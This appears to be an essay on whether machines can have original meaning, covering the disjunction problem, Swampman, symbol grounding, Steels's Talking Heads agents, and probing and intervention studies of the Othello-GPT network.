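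Fodor ignores history in his own theory, *asymmetric dependence*, and compares causal connections as they are now. Suppose a woman sees a horse at dusk and thinks "dog".

1. Dogs cause her to have this thought, and so do horses at dusk.
2. If dogs didn't cause it, horses at dusk wouldn't either, because they cause it only by looking like dogs.
3. If horses at dusk didn't cause it, perhaps because she had better glasses, dogs still would.
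4. So the connection with horses depends on the connection with dogs, but not the other way round. The thought means "dog", and the horse has caused a mistake.

With the coin machine, by contrast, an engineer who adjusts the sensor to reject US quarters will also make it reject quarter-balboas, and vice versa, because the sensor can't distinguish them. Neither connection depends on the other in the one-sided way Fodor requires, so his theory gives no reason to call accepting either coin an error. The theory doesn't even make it an error to accept a slug that is slightly too light. The engineer could narrow the limits to exclude the slug and keep the quarters, but could also move them to exclude the quarters and keep the slug. Quarters have priority over the slug only if we consider why engineers built the machine.

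Fodor would have been content with this. *Evolution, error, and intentionality* (1990) recounts that Dennett once suggested using a vending machine that accepts a slug to start a discussion of error. Fodor replied at once that the case was irrelevant, because Searle was right that artifacts have only derived meaning.

The theory also has trouble with people. Dogs make the woman think "dog" only through the light that reaches her eyes. If those patterns of light didn't cause the thought, dogs wouldn't either, so the thought seems to be about patterns of light. Fodor could answer, much as Dretske did, that no single pattern is essential, because dogs can look, sound and smell different on every occasion. Another problem is explaining *why* the connection with horses depends on the connection with dogs. The obvious explanation is that she took the horse for a dog, but this assumes that her thought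 was about dogs. Fodor can avoid this circular reasoning by saying that the dependence only has to exist, whatever explains it, but then the reason for the dependence, which is the most interesting part, is left unexplained.

Neither approach has won general agreement. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that Fodor's present dependencies and Dretske's historical functions both fall short of what their inventors hoped for. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports that three philosophers from Rutgers, where Fodor taught for many years, said it was accepted wisdom there that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The blogger still thought the theories had made important progress.

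### The calculator and the sniffer dog

Dretske applied his ideas to computers in a 1985 lecture, "Machines and the Mental", where he denied that a pocket calculator really adds. People press 7, + and 5 and read 12 as the sum, but what these symbols stand for does not affect what the calculator does. He thought the question was important, and in a passage quoted in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, he describes the fear that if a machine can even add, "the barriers between mind and machine have been breached". *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (Dretske 1986) adds that symbols are information only if they have some relevance to whatever handles them.

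This sounds like the formality claim, which is as true of neurons as of circuits. Dretske therefore had to explain how meaning could affect what a *person* does. Beckermann's *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* (1989) discusses Dretske's main example, a police dog that wags its tail when it smells marijuana in a suitcase. A state of the dog's brain indicates marijuana and makes the tail move. Dretske accepts that the corresponding state in the dog's handler has the same meaning. But he says the fact that the state has this meaning helps to explain only the handler's behaviour, not the dog's.

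Dretske illustrates this with a doorbell. A ringing bell means that someone is at the door because the two usually go together. People who have been exposed to this correlation, directly or indirectly, come to respond to the bell differently, so the correlation has changed which nerves the sound activates. He compares the correlation to the difference in weight between a basketball and a bowling ball, which is abstract but still tips a balance.

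Beckermann replies with the example of a dog called Hasso, whose owner rings a bell whenever there is food in the kitchen. Hasso learns to run to the kitchen when he hears it. If the doorbell example shows that meaning affects people, this one shows that it also affects dogs, which Dretske denied. Later the owner starts ringing the bell only when it is raining. The bell now means rain, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen, even if there is no food. Beckermann concludes that Hasso responds to the meaning he has come to associate with the bell, not the meaning it has.

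He is right that the bell's new meaning doesn't affect Hasso. But the old correlation with food explains why the sound now makes him run, and this seems enough for a weaker version of Dretske's claim. In 1988 Dretske said that a state gets the kind of content that explains behaviour only through learning. On this version the police dog passes the test, because its trainers rewarded it when the smell was there. The calculator still fails, because it didn't learn to print 12. The facts of arithmetic help to explain why its circuits are as they are, but only because an engineer knew them.

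### A coin machine that learns

We can therefore conclude little from Dretske's argument about machines that learn. To judge them, we need to know whether learning gives a machine's states more meaning than a designer could.

Nicholas Shea's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as one of the most influential recent ones, covers both cases. Shea (2018) looks for systems that produce some outcome *robustly*, in response to different inputs and in different conditions. A plant that closes its flowers when either the temperature or the light changes barely qualifies, and one that responds only to temperature doesn't. Something must also have *stabilized* the outcome, meaning that the system now produces it because of natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival. Finally, the system must produce the outcome through internal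 states that carry information about its surroundings, or whose relations to one another match relations in the world.

Shea allows a designer's purpose to take the place of stabilization, so an artifact can have states with content. This doesn't make the content original. A theory that explains original meaning by functions would be circular if those functions depended on what somebody had in mind. In the ordinary coin machine, for example, Q has the function of indicating quarters only because people want quarters. The machine may not even be robust, since it responds to coins in only one way.

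Suppose instead that engineers build a coin tester that sets its own limits. Each evening the bank reports which of the day's coins it refused, and the tester adjusts itself to accept fewer coins of that sort. After a year in Panama, it relies on a combination of weight, thickness and the sound of the coin as it drops. No engineer chose this combination, and nobody knows what it is. We can still say that the tester is wrong when it accepts a slug, because it developed its limits by adjusting to which coins the bank would take. This standard comes from the tester's history, so it would be the same even if everyone misread the engineers' notes.

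The engineers still chose the bank's refusals as the signal to learn from. If that makes the meaning derived, however, it also makes a guide dog's recognition of kerbs derived, because a trainer chose the rewards. Hardly anyone would say that the dog recognises kerbs only in the sense that people interpret it that way. It seems better to separate two ways of depending on people. The learned state depends on them for its *origin*, as the dog's does, but it doesn't depend on them for its *interpretation*, as ink on paper does. The borrowed-meaning claim, as defined at the start, concerns interpretation, and the learning machine looks like a counterexample to it. (Training also gives the internal states of a language model functions that nobody chose one by one.)

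Unlike the dog, which wants its reward, the tester has nothing to gain from the bank's approval, so it fails Smith's stronger condition that getting things right should matter to the machine. If that condition is necessary for original meaning, learning alone isn't enough.

Millikan's theory makes the line between the two kinds of function less important. Millikan (1989) says in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that an item can have a *derived proper function*, which comes from the function of whatever produced it. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* gives the example of a screwdriver, which gets the function of driving one particular screw from its user's intention. On her theory, that intention also has a function, which traces back to natural selection or learning. The designer is then one stage in a longer history, and the screwdriver's function is as real as the intention's.

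### Is human meaning derived as well?

Dennett draws the more radical conclusion that if a robot's thoughts have only derived meaning, so do ours. He imagines someone who wants to live to see the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to guard their hibernating body until then. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make plans that its builder can't foresee. A believer in borrowed meaning has to say that all of the robot's thoughts have only derived meaning, because the builder made it for a purpose. Dennett then points out that people are in the same position, since on the biologist Richard Dawkins's picture, human bodies are survival machines that natural selection has built to preserve genes.

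In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) says he was dumbfounded when philosophers dismissed this as too radical, since nobody contests the biology. But his critics can accept the biology and still reject the conclusion. Searle holds that people's thoughts have intrinsic meaning and that natural selection has no purposes to pass on. In his view, hearts are *for* pumping blood only to people who value survival. Dretske thinks an individual's learning gives its states functions of their own, whereas an instrument's functions come from us. Fodor argues that natural selection can't determine whether the frog's signal means flies or small dark things. A person's belief about flies is definitely about flies, so he concludes that its content must come from somewhere else.

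Dennett agrees with Fodor about natural selection but denies that people's beliefs are any more definite. He imagines a tribe with a word, "glug", for the invisible gas that sometimes explodes in their marshes, which has always been methane. We show them acetylene, another explosive gas, and they call it glug. They are wrong if "glug" means methane, but right if it means any gas in the wider chemical family that both belong to. Nothing they have said or done, or are now disposed to do, favours either reading. Once we teach them some chemistry they will have to choose, but Dennett sees no reason to think they had already chosen. He thinks that for the coin machine and for us too, when the facts about function support more than one reading, no deeper fact shows which is correct.

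The example is persuasive, but it reveals only limited uncertainty about meaning. "Glug" may not distinguish methane from acetylene, but it certainly doesn't mean "canoe", just as the logic gate didn't compute "exclusive or". So we can accept Dennett's point about the tribe without agreeing that meaning depends on whoever is interpreting it.

Dennett's use of "derived" is more doubtful. Words about Napoleon get their meaning from people who already have thoughts about Napoleon. Natural selection has no thoughts, so meaning that comes from it isn't derived in the ordinary sense. Dennett could reply that the word doesn't matter, as long as we agree that meaning can come from a process that means nothing itself. But if we agree to that, human meaning may be original after all, and the robot becomes the difficult case. The only difference is that the robot's maker had a mind, and it would be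 odd if the robot's thoughts meant less because something intelligent had made it. We find this the strongest part of Dennett's argument. It counts against denying original meaning to all artifacts, however complex, simply because someone designed them.

### Swampman

If functions depend on history, two physically identical things can differ in meaning. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, rearranges its particles into an exact copy of him. The copy walks home, greets Davidson's friends and talks about philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. But Swampman, as Davidson called him, has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so his parts have no functions that depend on history. According to the theories of Dretske and Millikan, his thoughts are therefore not about anything.

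Many people find this absurd. It seems even more absurd given that an exact copy of Davidson's brain would presumably have his experiences. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that is already a state with content.

Defenders of the historical theories have answered in different ways. Neander argued that we automatically but mistakenly credit Swampman's eyes with a function and his thoughts with content, because in nature anything as intricate as an eye is the result of selection. She and Millikan also compared the case with water. People in 1700 could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but this didn't show that such water was possible. Papineau answers that the theory describes what meaning is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Critics reply that if a being without any history could have thoughts, a theory that explains thought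 by history doesn't identify what thought is.

Others don't require a long history. On Bence Nanay's account, a part has a function if performing it *would* help the creature to survive, so Swampman's eyes have functions from the start. Shea's account may allow a compromise, because it counts contributions to a system's own survival. On this view, Swampman's inner states have no content when he first opens his eyes, but they begin to acquire it after he has found food and avoided traffic for a while.

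The intuition that Swampman has thoughts also weakens as he fits his surroundings less well, as *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* points out. If lightning had created him on a planet where nobody spoke anything like English, it would be hard to say what many of his thoughts were about, though he might still have thoughts about the objects around him. So at least part of the meaning his thoughts appear to have comes from the world he happens to fit into, and copying a brain exactly doesn't reproduce that world.

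The intuition almost disappears with computers. People copy a program for what the original does, so a copied program isn't like Swampman. The closest case is the copy of vi that a freak electrical fault put into memory. If its x key didn't delete a character, we would have no reason to say anything had gone wrong. If lightning had turned the tree into a coin tester, few people would think it made an error by accepting the first slug that fell into it. But if someone found it in the swamp and installed it in Panama, it would have a function from then on, and accepting a slug would be an error.

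## A Chinese-only dictionary and robots that name what they see

The coin machine's sensor connects the state Q with coins, but most symbols in a dictionary or a semantic network are connected only with other symbols. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad asked how such symbols could mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who read them.

Harnad's example is a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. If you know no Chinese and look up a word, you find more Chinese characters, and looking those up leads only to more. Harnad compares this to a merry-go-round. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually work out what the words mean, as scholars have done with ancient scripts, because they know a lot about the world and about what people tend to write down. But Harnad thinks it would be impossible to learn a *first* language from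 the dictionary alone, and that a machine that only handles symbols is in the same position.

Harnad accepted Searle's Chinese room argument. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's own criticism covers only programs that handle symbols by rules, while Searle's also covers neural networks. Harnad also thought his problem had a solution, and that neural networks could be part of it.

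Fodor argued that symbols get their meaning from the right connections with the world. Harnad replied that working out which connections are right is almost the same task as explaining thought, so a designer can't just add a camera to a finished symbol system and expect it to identify what its symbols refer to.

### From horses to zebras

Harnad proposed to build the connection from the senses upwards. A horse casts a shape on the retina, and the system keeps a copy of that shape. It can judge how alike two animals look by laying one copy over another. It can't yet tell which animals are horses, because the shapes of horses differ only gradually from those of mules and donkeys.

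To name a horse, a robot needs a detector that ignores most of the image and responds only to features that separate horses from whatever it might confuse with them. Some detectors may be innate, but Harnad thought people learn most of them. He suggested that a neural network could learn them from images and feedback about the images' names.

The system then attaches the name "horse" to what the detector picks out. If it has learned "stripes" in the same way, someone can teach it "zebra" with the description "horse & stripes", and it can recognise the first zebra it sees. Unlike a definition in the Chinese dictionary, which leads only to more words, this one leads to two detectors. Harnad thought the system could build the rest of its language by combining words in this way.

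Harnad wrote that a photograph of a horse stands for a horse only because someone interprets it that way, and that the same is true of the system's images of horses. Even the name is at first only a noise that the system reliably makes when it sees a horse. It becomes a symbol once the system can combine it with others to make statements. Harnad set two tests for whether meaning belongs to the system itself. Its symbols must make sense together, and it must be able to distinguish, identify and describe the things they refer to. He added that passing both tests would not guarantee that the system had subjective meaning.

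A detector for horses will sometimes respond to a mule. We can call this an error, and avoid the disjunction problem, because the feedback during training was about horses. But whoever gave the feedback already knew which animals were horses. Harnad's system therefore depends, at least during training, on a teacher whose words have meaning.

### Two cameras and a white board

The AI researcher Luc Steels wanted to see whether machines could do without the teacher. His Talking Heads experiment first ran in public in Antwerp, from June to October 1999. *The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015) describes two motorised cameras, about a metre apart, facing a white board with coloured paper shapes on it. Programs called agents took turns using the cameras and travelled over the internet to similar boards in other cities. A new agent had no words or categories.

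The agent divides the camera's image into patches and measures each one on several scales from 0 to 1. In a simplified example, Steels uses horizontal position, vertical position and shade of grey. A triangle scores 0.35, 0.40 and 0.33, and a rectangle 0.70, 0.85 and 0.33. The agent makes categories by cutting a scale in half, and can cut the halves again. Cutting the vertical scale at 0.5 separates the triangle from the rectangle. Steels calls the two categories "lower" and "upper" for his readers, but the agents don't use these labels, so McDermott's renaming test would remove nothing.

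The agents play a guessing game:

1. One agent, the speaker, turns its camera to part of the board. The other, the hearer, turns to the same part.
2. The speaker picks a shape and looks for a category that fits it but none of the other shapes in view. If it has no such category, it makes one.
3. It utters the word it associates most strongly with that category, or invents a word from random syllables.
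4. The hearer looks up the word, applies its own category to its own image, and points to a shape by aiming its camera at it.
5. If this is the speaker's shape, the game succeeds. If not, the speaker points to the shape, and the hearer guesses what the word could have meant.

Suppose the speaker picks the triangle, settles on "lower" and invents the word "lu". The hearer doesn't know the word, so the speaker points. But the triangle is also on the left, so the hearer may store "lu" as "left". The next game with these shapes will succeed even though the two agents associate different categories with the word. The difference causes a problem only when a scene has several shapes on the left. The hearer can't choose between them, so the speaker points to the low one, and the hearer stores "lower" as a second meaning of "lu".

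Each agent keeps a score for every pairing of a word with a meaning. After a success, both agents raise the score of the pairing they used and lower the scores of its rivals. After a failure, they lower the score of the pairing they used. Since agents choose the words with the highest scores, a word with a small lead gets more use, succeeds more often and usually replaces its rivals. In *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, Steels, Kaplan and colleagues follow the word "bozopite" through 250,000 games, during which its meaning shifted back and forth between "large in area" and "wide". Large shapes are usually wide, so the agents needed tall, narrow ones to tell the meanings apart.

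In the four months of the first experiment, the agents played 400,000 games and their number grew to just under 2,000. They produced 8,000 words and 500 concepts, but settled on about 100 words for regular use. The core of this vocabulary was eight words meaning red, green, blue, bright, left, right, up and down. A shared vocabulary took about a week to form. Steels writes that the agents' success rate in guessing the right shape gradually rose to almost 100 per cent.

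The vocabulary depended on accurate pointing. When a camera got knocked out of position, the agents pointed to the wrong shapes, and Steels and colleagues report that the errors destroyed the agents' language. In their simulation with 20 agents and 10 meanings, no vocabulary formed while the pointing was unreliable. Once accurate pointing had let one form, it survived when the pointing became unreliable again. It could also survive when they replaced one agent every 100 games, but it collapsed when they replaced one every 10.

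In Harnad's terms, these agents have detectors with names attached, but the game gives them no way to define one word by means of others, as he does with "zebra". The word "malewina" might mean "high up, far to the left and not very red", but no part of the word stands for any part of that meaning. In *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Cangelosi writes that the step from words tied to things to relations between symbols is the part of the problem that needs the most research.

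### Steels's claim to have solved the problem

Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, concedes a good deal to the critics of AI. In the early 1970s, the robot Shakey could obey a command to go into the next room and approach a big pyramid, but its designers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" should mean and programmed that in. Robots that learn from labelled examples do more for themselves, but a person still chooses the examples and supplies the words. Steels concludes that in both cases the meaning comes from people. The same objection applies to Harnad's teacher.

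He held that a robot solves the problem only if it sets up its own categories and words, and he thought his robots had done this. By 2008 his team had moved from the two cameras to robot dogs and humanoid robots, which played a similar game with colour samples on a table. His evidence was that the robots almost always succeeded at the game. If they had not coordinated their categories and words, they would have done no better than chance.

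Others were not convinced. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) says that researchers have proposed many solutions but none seems to solve the problem of aboutness. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still presents symbol grounding as a criticism of theories that represent meaning in logic.

### Looking for smuggled meaning

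In 2005 the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi reviewed eight strategies for solving the problem and objected that they relied on meaning somebody had put in. They proposed that any real solution must meet a condition they called "zero semantic commitment". In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, Müller (2015) quotes its three parts from a later book by Floridi. The agent must not start with any meaning built in. Nobody who already understands meaning may supply it from outside. But the agent may have its own capacities and resources.

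Steels's robots do fairly well on categories, since nobody gave them "lower" or "left". But the designers decided that every agent would measure position and colour, and they chose the scales. An agent can form categories only by dividing these scales, so it could never form one for shiny things if no scale measured shine. Taddeo and Floridi could accept the scales as capacities, though a scale for height already separates height from everything else in the image.

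The words are a less clear case. During the public experiment, visitors to a website could teach words to the agents. One word that displaced all the competing words was "wogglesplat". It may have come from a visitor, since it doesn't look much like the words the agents make up, such as "wabido" or "bimaku". Steels could reply that the method also works without people taking part.

The rules of the game are harder to defend. Steels and colleagues say they programmed the agents to cooperate, share a goal and follow a script. They also programmed the hearer to treat the direction of the speaker's camera as a sign for whatever is there, so it doesn't have to learn that a speaker aiming its camera at a triangle is singling out the triangle. The agents therefore have one sign that refers to things before they invent their first word, and they use it to correct all the others. On a strict reading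 of the condition, the meaning of that first sign comes from the designers.

Müller thinks nobody, including Taddeo and Floridi, could meet the condition. Their solution is a simple robot that follows a wall and associates symbols with the internal states that accompany its actions. They insist that the robot has no goals. Müller asks how it then differs from a sunflower turning towards the sun. A symbol has meaning only if there are right and wrong ways to use it, and without a goal nothing the robot does counts as a success or a failure. If the robot has a goal, the goal was either built in or came from outside, and he thinks the condition excludes both.

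A human baby would also fail the condition, because babies are born with hunger and other drives and learn to speak from people who already can. Floridi could answer that the condition is for explaining how meaning first arose, when there were no speakers to learn from. But then it isn't a fair test of whether a particular robot's words have meaning, any more than it is of a child's.

### Müller's two problems

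Müller posted this paper online in 2025 together with an older one, but neither is recent. The paper on which problem to solve is dated "21st October, 2013". Müller notes at the top of the other, *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems* (Müller 2009), that "The published version is earlier (2006) than this one".

The older paper argues that a purely computational system can't acquire meaning at all:

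1. Such a system works either on symbols that already mean something to it or on symbols that don't.
2. If they already mean something, computing can't be where they got their meaning, since the system needed meaningful symbols before it could start.
3. If they mean nothing to it, the system has to acquire meaning without wanting, noticing or intending anything, because those states are already about something.
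4. But a word can't acquire a reference without such states. "Gold" has causal connections with jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks as well as with the metal, and it refers to the metal because speakers intend it to.
5. So if the system has any meaning, someone or something must have built it in.

Müller adds that interaction with the environment doesn't help, because a system that only manipulates symbols has no desire to refer to anything. He suggests that people have this desire and computers lack it.

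The fourth step is the weak one. Theories of function try to pick out the right cause without assuming an intention, and with a learning machine they can draw on the corrections it receives. An agent's use of "lu" is causally connected to the lamp that lights the board and to the camera's wiring, but the agent's corrections depend on which shape it points to. Müller himself thinks science can explain how a species came to have meaning, which must have happened without any earlier intentions. Without the fourth step, his argument supports little more than the permutation result did.

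In the later paper, Müller divides the grounding problem in two, as Chalmers had done with consciousness. The hard problem is how physics gives rise to meaning, which for Müller includes the experience of understanding. He thinks work on robots doesn't address it. The easy problem is how to explain, and reproduce in machines, what meaning does for people and what it enables them to do. He wants researchers to work on the easy problem, and he lists Steels's experiments among the existing answers. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) also calls Harnad's problem ill-posed, because Harnad starts with the idea of a ready-made symbol system and then asks how to connect it to the world.

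The advice is sensible for engineers, but the division into two problems leaves out the question of whether "lu" refers to shapes on the board. We can ask that without asking what it is like to be the agent, and answering it takes more than describing what the agent can do.

### What the camera adds

Müller objects that Steels's robots are still machines that only manipulate symbols, and that a model of lactation doesn't produce milk. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because the robots actually turn their cameras towards a triangle rather than just model pointing at it. But he is right that a camera supplies patterns. The triangle's height ends up in memory as the number 0.40, which someone could have typed in. Searle made the same point against the robot reply.

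These patterns do differ from a word such as "lu", which we could replace everywhere with "G1073" without affecting the game. We can't give the heights arbitrary codes, because if neighbouring heights no longer had neighbouring numbers, cutting the scale in half would no longer separate low shapes from high ones. Harnad meant this when he said that grounded symbols correspond to shapes that are *not* arbitrary. But a list of typed numbers could have the same order, so this can't be the whole difference.

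The agents also adjust their words according to what is on the board. Their two cameras stand in different places and never produce the same image, so a shape near the middle can be on the left for one agent and on the right for the other. If the speaker says its word for "left", the hearer may point to a different shape. The game then fails, and the speaker lowers the word's score, even though the word was right for the speaker's own image. The agents have to agree on the shape on the board. That is a reason to say that their words are about the shapes and not about numbers in memory, which nobody could say of SHRDLU's blocks. If the agents had invented numbers instead of images, there would be no shape for either of them to get wrong.

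So a camera alone doesn't turn instructions into meaning, but it can when the machine also acts on what it sees and changes how it uses a word after a mistake. "Lu" is still an instruction, since it makes the hearer turn its camera, but the hearer can execute every step perfectly and still turn to the wrong shape. As with the coin tester that learned from the bank, people chose what counts as a mistake, but a mistake can occur without an interpreter.

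Müller asks who the game is a success for, and the answer is presumably Steels. An agent that fails loses only a few points, so getting things right matters no more to it than to the coin tester.

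## The board inside a network trained on Othello moves

Steels's agents made their own categories, but he chose the scales they divided. Nobody chose any scales for Othello-GPT, a network that learned from lists of moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) wanted to know whether such a network learns only which moves tend to follow which, or also keeps track of the board.

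In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with two discs of each colour in the middle. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but a reader has to follow all the changes to work out the colours.

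The lists contained numbers from 1 to 60, one for each square outside the middle four. Square A4 was 4, for instance, and H6 was 58. Li and colleagues gave the network no rules, no board and no hint that any of the numbers stood for neighbouring squares, so McDermott's renaming test would have nothing to remove. The network's only task was to predict the next number in a list. Its main version learned from 20 million games that a program generated by picking legal moves at random.

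After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before. Li and colleagues also trained a copy without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. On games it had never seen, this copy's predictions were illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time, so the network hadn't simply memorised games.

### Reading the board with a probe

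Othello-GPT is tiny by current standards. It has 25.3 million weights, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), one of several recent studies that still use it. For each move in a list, the network has 512 activations, which go through eight layers of calculation. Each layer adds to their values, partly using the activations for earlier moves.

Li and colleagues looked for the board among these numbers using a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's internal activity. Researchers train a probe on examples where they know the answer, leave the network unchanged, and then test the probe on new examples. Here, each probe used the activations at one layer to classify a particular square as black, white or empty.

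Linear probes multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results to get a score for each answer, and pick the answer with the highest score. They were wrong about more than 20 per cent of squares at every layer. Non-linear probes, which were small neural networks, were wrong about 1.7 per cent at the best layer.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that a non-linear probe might work out the board by itself from traces of the moves, since the moves determine the board. Li and colleagues partly answered this by testing the same kind of probe on an untrained network. That network also contains traces of the moves, but the probe had an error rate of about 26 per cent.

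In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they tested whether a disc was black or white. The network instead codes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes for mine, yours and empty classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, and a linear probe is too simple to work out the board by itself.

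The linear probes failed on colour because a disc is white when either it is "mine" or it is black's turn, but not both. This is the "exclusive or" function, which no weighted sum can compute. In tests by Nanda and colleagues, linear probes for colour classified about 75 per cent of squares correctly. About 53 per cent of squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised the empty squares and guessed the colours of the rest would do about as well.

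Nanda and colleagues warn researchers against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Smith's knowledge representation hypothesis concerns structures that outside observers "naturally take" to represent something. The researchers' experiments showed that the network did not represent the pieces as black and white, which is how an observer would naturally read them.

### Changing the board

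A probe shows that someone can read the board off the activations, but later layers might ignore those activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that claims about what goes on inside a network need causal evidence, and that a successful probe doesn't justify saying that the network represents a property. To get causal evidence, researchers use an *intervention*, in which they change the activations and watch what happens to the output.

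Suppose black opens with C5, which traps the white disc at D5 and turns it black. In the notation of Li and colleagues, letters are rows and numbers are columns, so the middle of the board now looks like this, with white's legal moves marked:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | | | | |
| C | | legal | black | legal |
| D | | black | black | |
| E | | white | black | legal |
| F | | | | |

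We now edit the activations so that the probe reads D5 as white, without changing the list of moves. If D5 were white, white could no longer move at C6, but could still move at C4 and E6, and could also move at B5, D3 and F5. So if later layers use the state that the probe reads, C6 should drop out of the network's predictions and the three new moves should appear.

Li and colleagues made 1,000 edits of this kind. If the edited board had five legal moves, for example, they took the network's top five predictions and counted each illegal prediction and each missing legal move as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position. As a baseline, they scored the predictions from before the edit against the edited board, which gave an average of 2.68. Each illegal prediction takes the place of a legal move and so counts as two errors, which means 0.12 errors per position is about one illegal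 prediction every 17 positions.

Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach. No such board had come up in the network's training, but its predictions fitted the edited boards just as well.

Li and colleagues had to adjust the activations in many small steps, but Nanda and colleagues only had to add a fixed list of 512 numbers, such as the one for "mine at D5", to the activations at each layer. They also tried removing discs, and changing discs late in the game.

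| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Disc changes colour (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Same, giving an unreachable board (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Disc changes colour (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Disc disappears (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Disc changes colour after move 30 (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.99 | 0.11 |

Damage to almost any part of a network will affect its output, but these edits changed the moves in the way that a changed board would. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. In their example, suddenly silencing a region of a zebra finch's brain impairs the bird's singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the singing recovers. The sudden effect alone would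 give a misleading idea of what the region does. Hu and colleagues recommend working out in advance what an intervention should change and what it should leave alone.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues comes close to this. They changed the state of each square in turn and measured how much this affected the network's top-ranked move. In almost all cases, the squares that made the move legal had a large effect and the others had a smaller one.

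Li and colleagues had to edit several layers in a row, because when they changed a disc at only one layer, the next layer could restore its real colour using activations they hadn't edited. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of networks that learned more than one version of the game, notes that editing every layer has the strongest effect but may go too far. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses only edited boards whose legal moves differ from those of the original, since otherwise the predictions could stay the same whether or not the edit had worked.

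### Harding's three conditions

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) uses three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science to judge whether a pattern of activations represents a property, and proposes a test for each.

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property. They meet this condition if someone can train a successful probe.
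- *Use*: the network uses this information to perform its task. To test this, we remove the information, leave everything else in the activations as it was, and check whether the output gets worse.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations can be wrong about the property. To test whether they are wrong in a particular case, we correct them and check whether the output improves.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation and not as a strict definition.

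Othello-GPT easily meets the information condition, but that means little unless it meets the others too. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a person wearing prisms that shift everything they see to one side. At first the person reaches for things in the wrong place, even though the states of their visual system carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's. A lack of information therefore can't explain the error.

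The interventions are good evidence that the network uses the board. They are more demanding than Harding's test because they replace information instead of removing it, and predict which moves will appear, not only that performance will drop. It would be a problem if the network contained two copies of the board, one that probes can read and another that it uses to choose its moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looked for a second copy after layer 5, where a linear probe classified 99.4 per cent of squares correctly. The researchers erased the part of the activations that the probe relied on, then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was right only 33 per cent of the time, which is what guessing among three answers would give. There may still be a copy that only a non-linear probe could find.

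It is harder to say how well the case meets the misrepresentation condition. When an edit makes D5 "mine" for white although the disc is really black, the network may predict B5, which is illegal in the actual game. We can reasonably call the edited state false, but the researchers caused the error, and Harding's test is for states that a network gets wrong by itself.

A second version of Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on only about 140,000 championship games, would be a good subject for the test. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time, and non-linear probes disagreed with the real board about 9.4 per cent of squares even at the best layer. For each disagreement, either the network represents the square incorrectly or the probe has misread the network. If correcting the network's representation of the square made an illegal prediction disappear, we would know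 that the representation had been false. Li and Nanda instead changed true states to false ones. Their edits show that the states can be false, but not how many of the network's own mistakes come from false states.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) does not include misrepresentation among its conditions for representation, because neither representing something nor misrepresenting it explains a system's behaviour on its own. That may be right for explaining behaviour, but if a state could never be false, we would face the disjunction problem again. In the Othello network, training supplies a standard of correctness, as the bank's refusals did for the coin tester.

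### A board or a collection of rules

A person can work out the colours by replaying the game, one move at a time. Nanda and colleagues point out that the network can't do this, because it would need a layer for every move and has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves. It must find the colours some other way, perhaps with many local rules. One might be that if black has just played C5, D5 was white and E5 is black, then D5 is now black. Sceptics can say that a network full of such rules has no model of Othello, only many tricks that happen to cover most of the board.

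The sceptics may be right about how the network works out the colours, but it could still have a board, because local rules can produce one. A weather map compiled from hundreds of stations, each reporting only on its own valley, is still a map of the whole country. Their point is a stronger objection to the claim that the network understands the rules of Othello, since a collection of local rules might leave gaps that a general rule wouldn't.

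The objection would be stronger if the rules led straight from the list to the legal moves without using a board. Nanda and colleagues found signs of this from about move 30, when the right moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. They suggest that simple shortcuts may work late in the game, when a growing share of the empty squares are legal moves. But their edits to the board still changed the predictions after move 30, so the network seems to use the board as well as the shortcuts.

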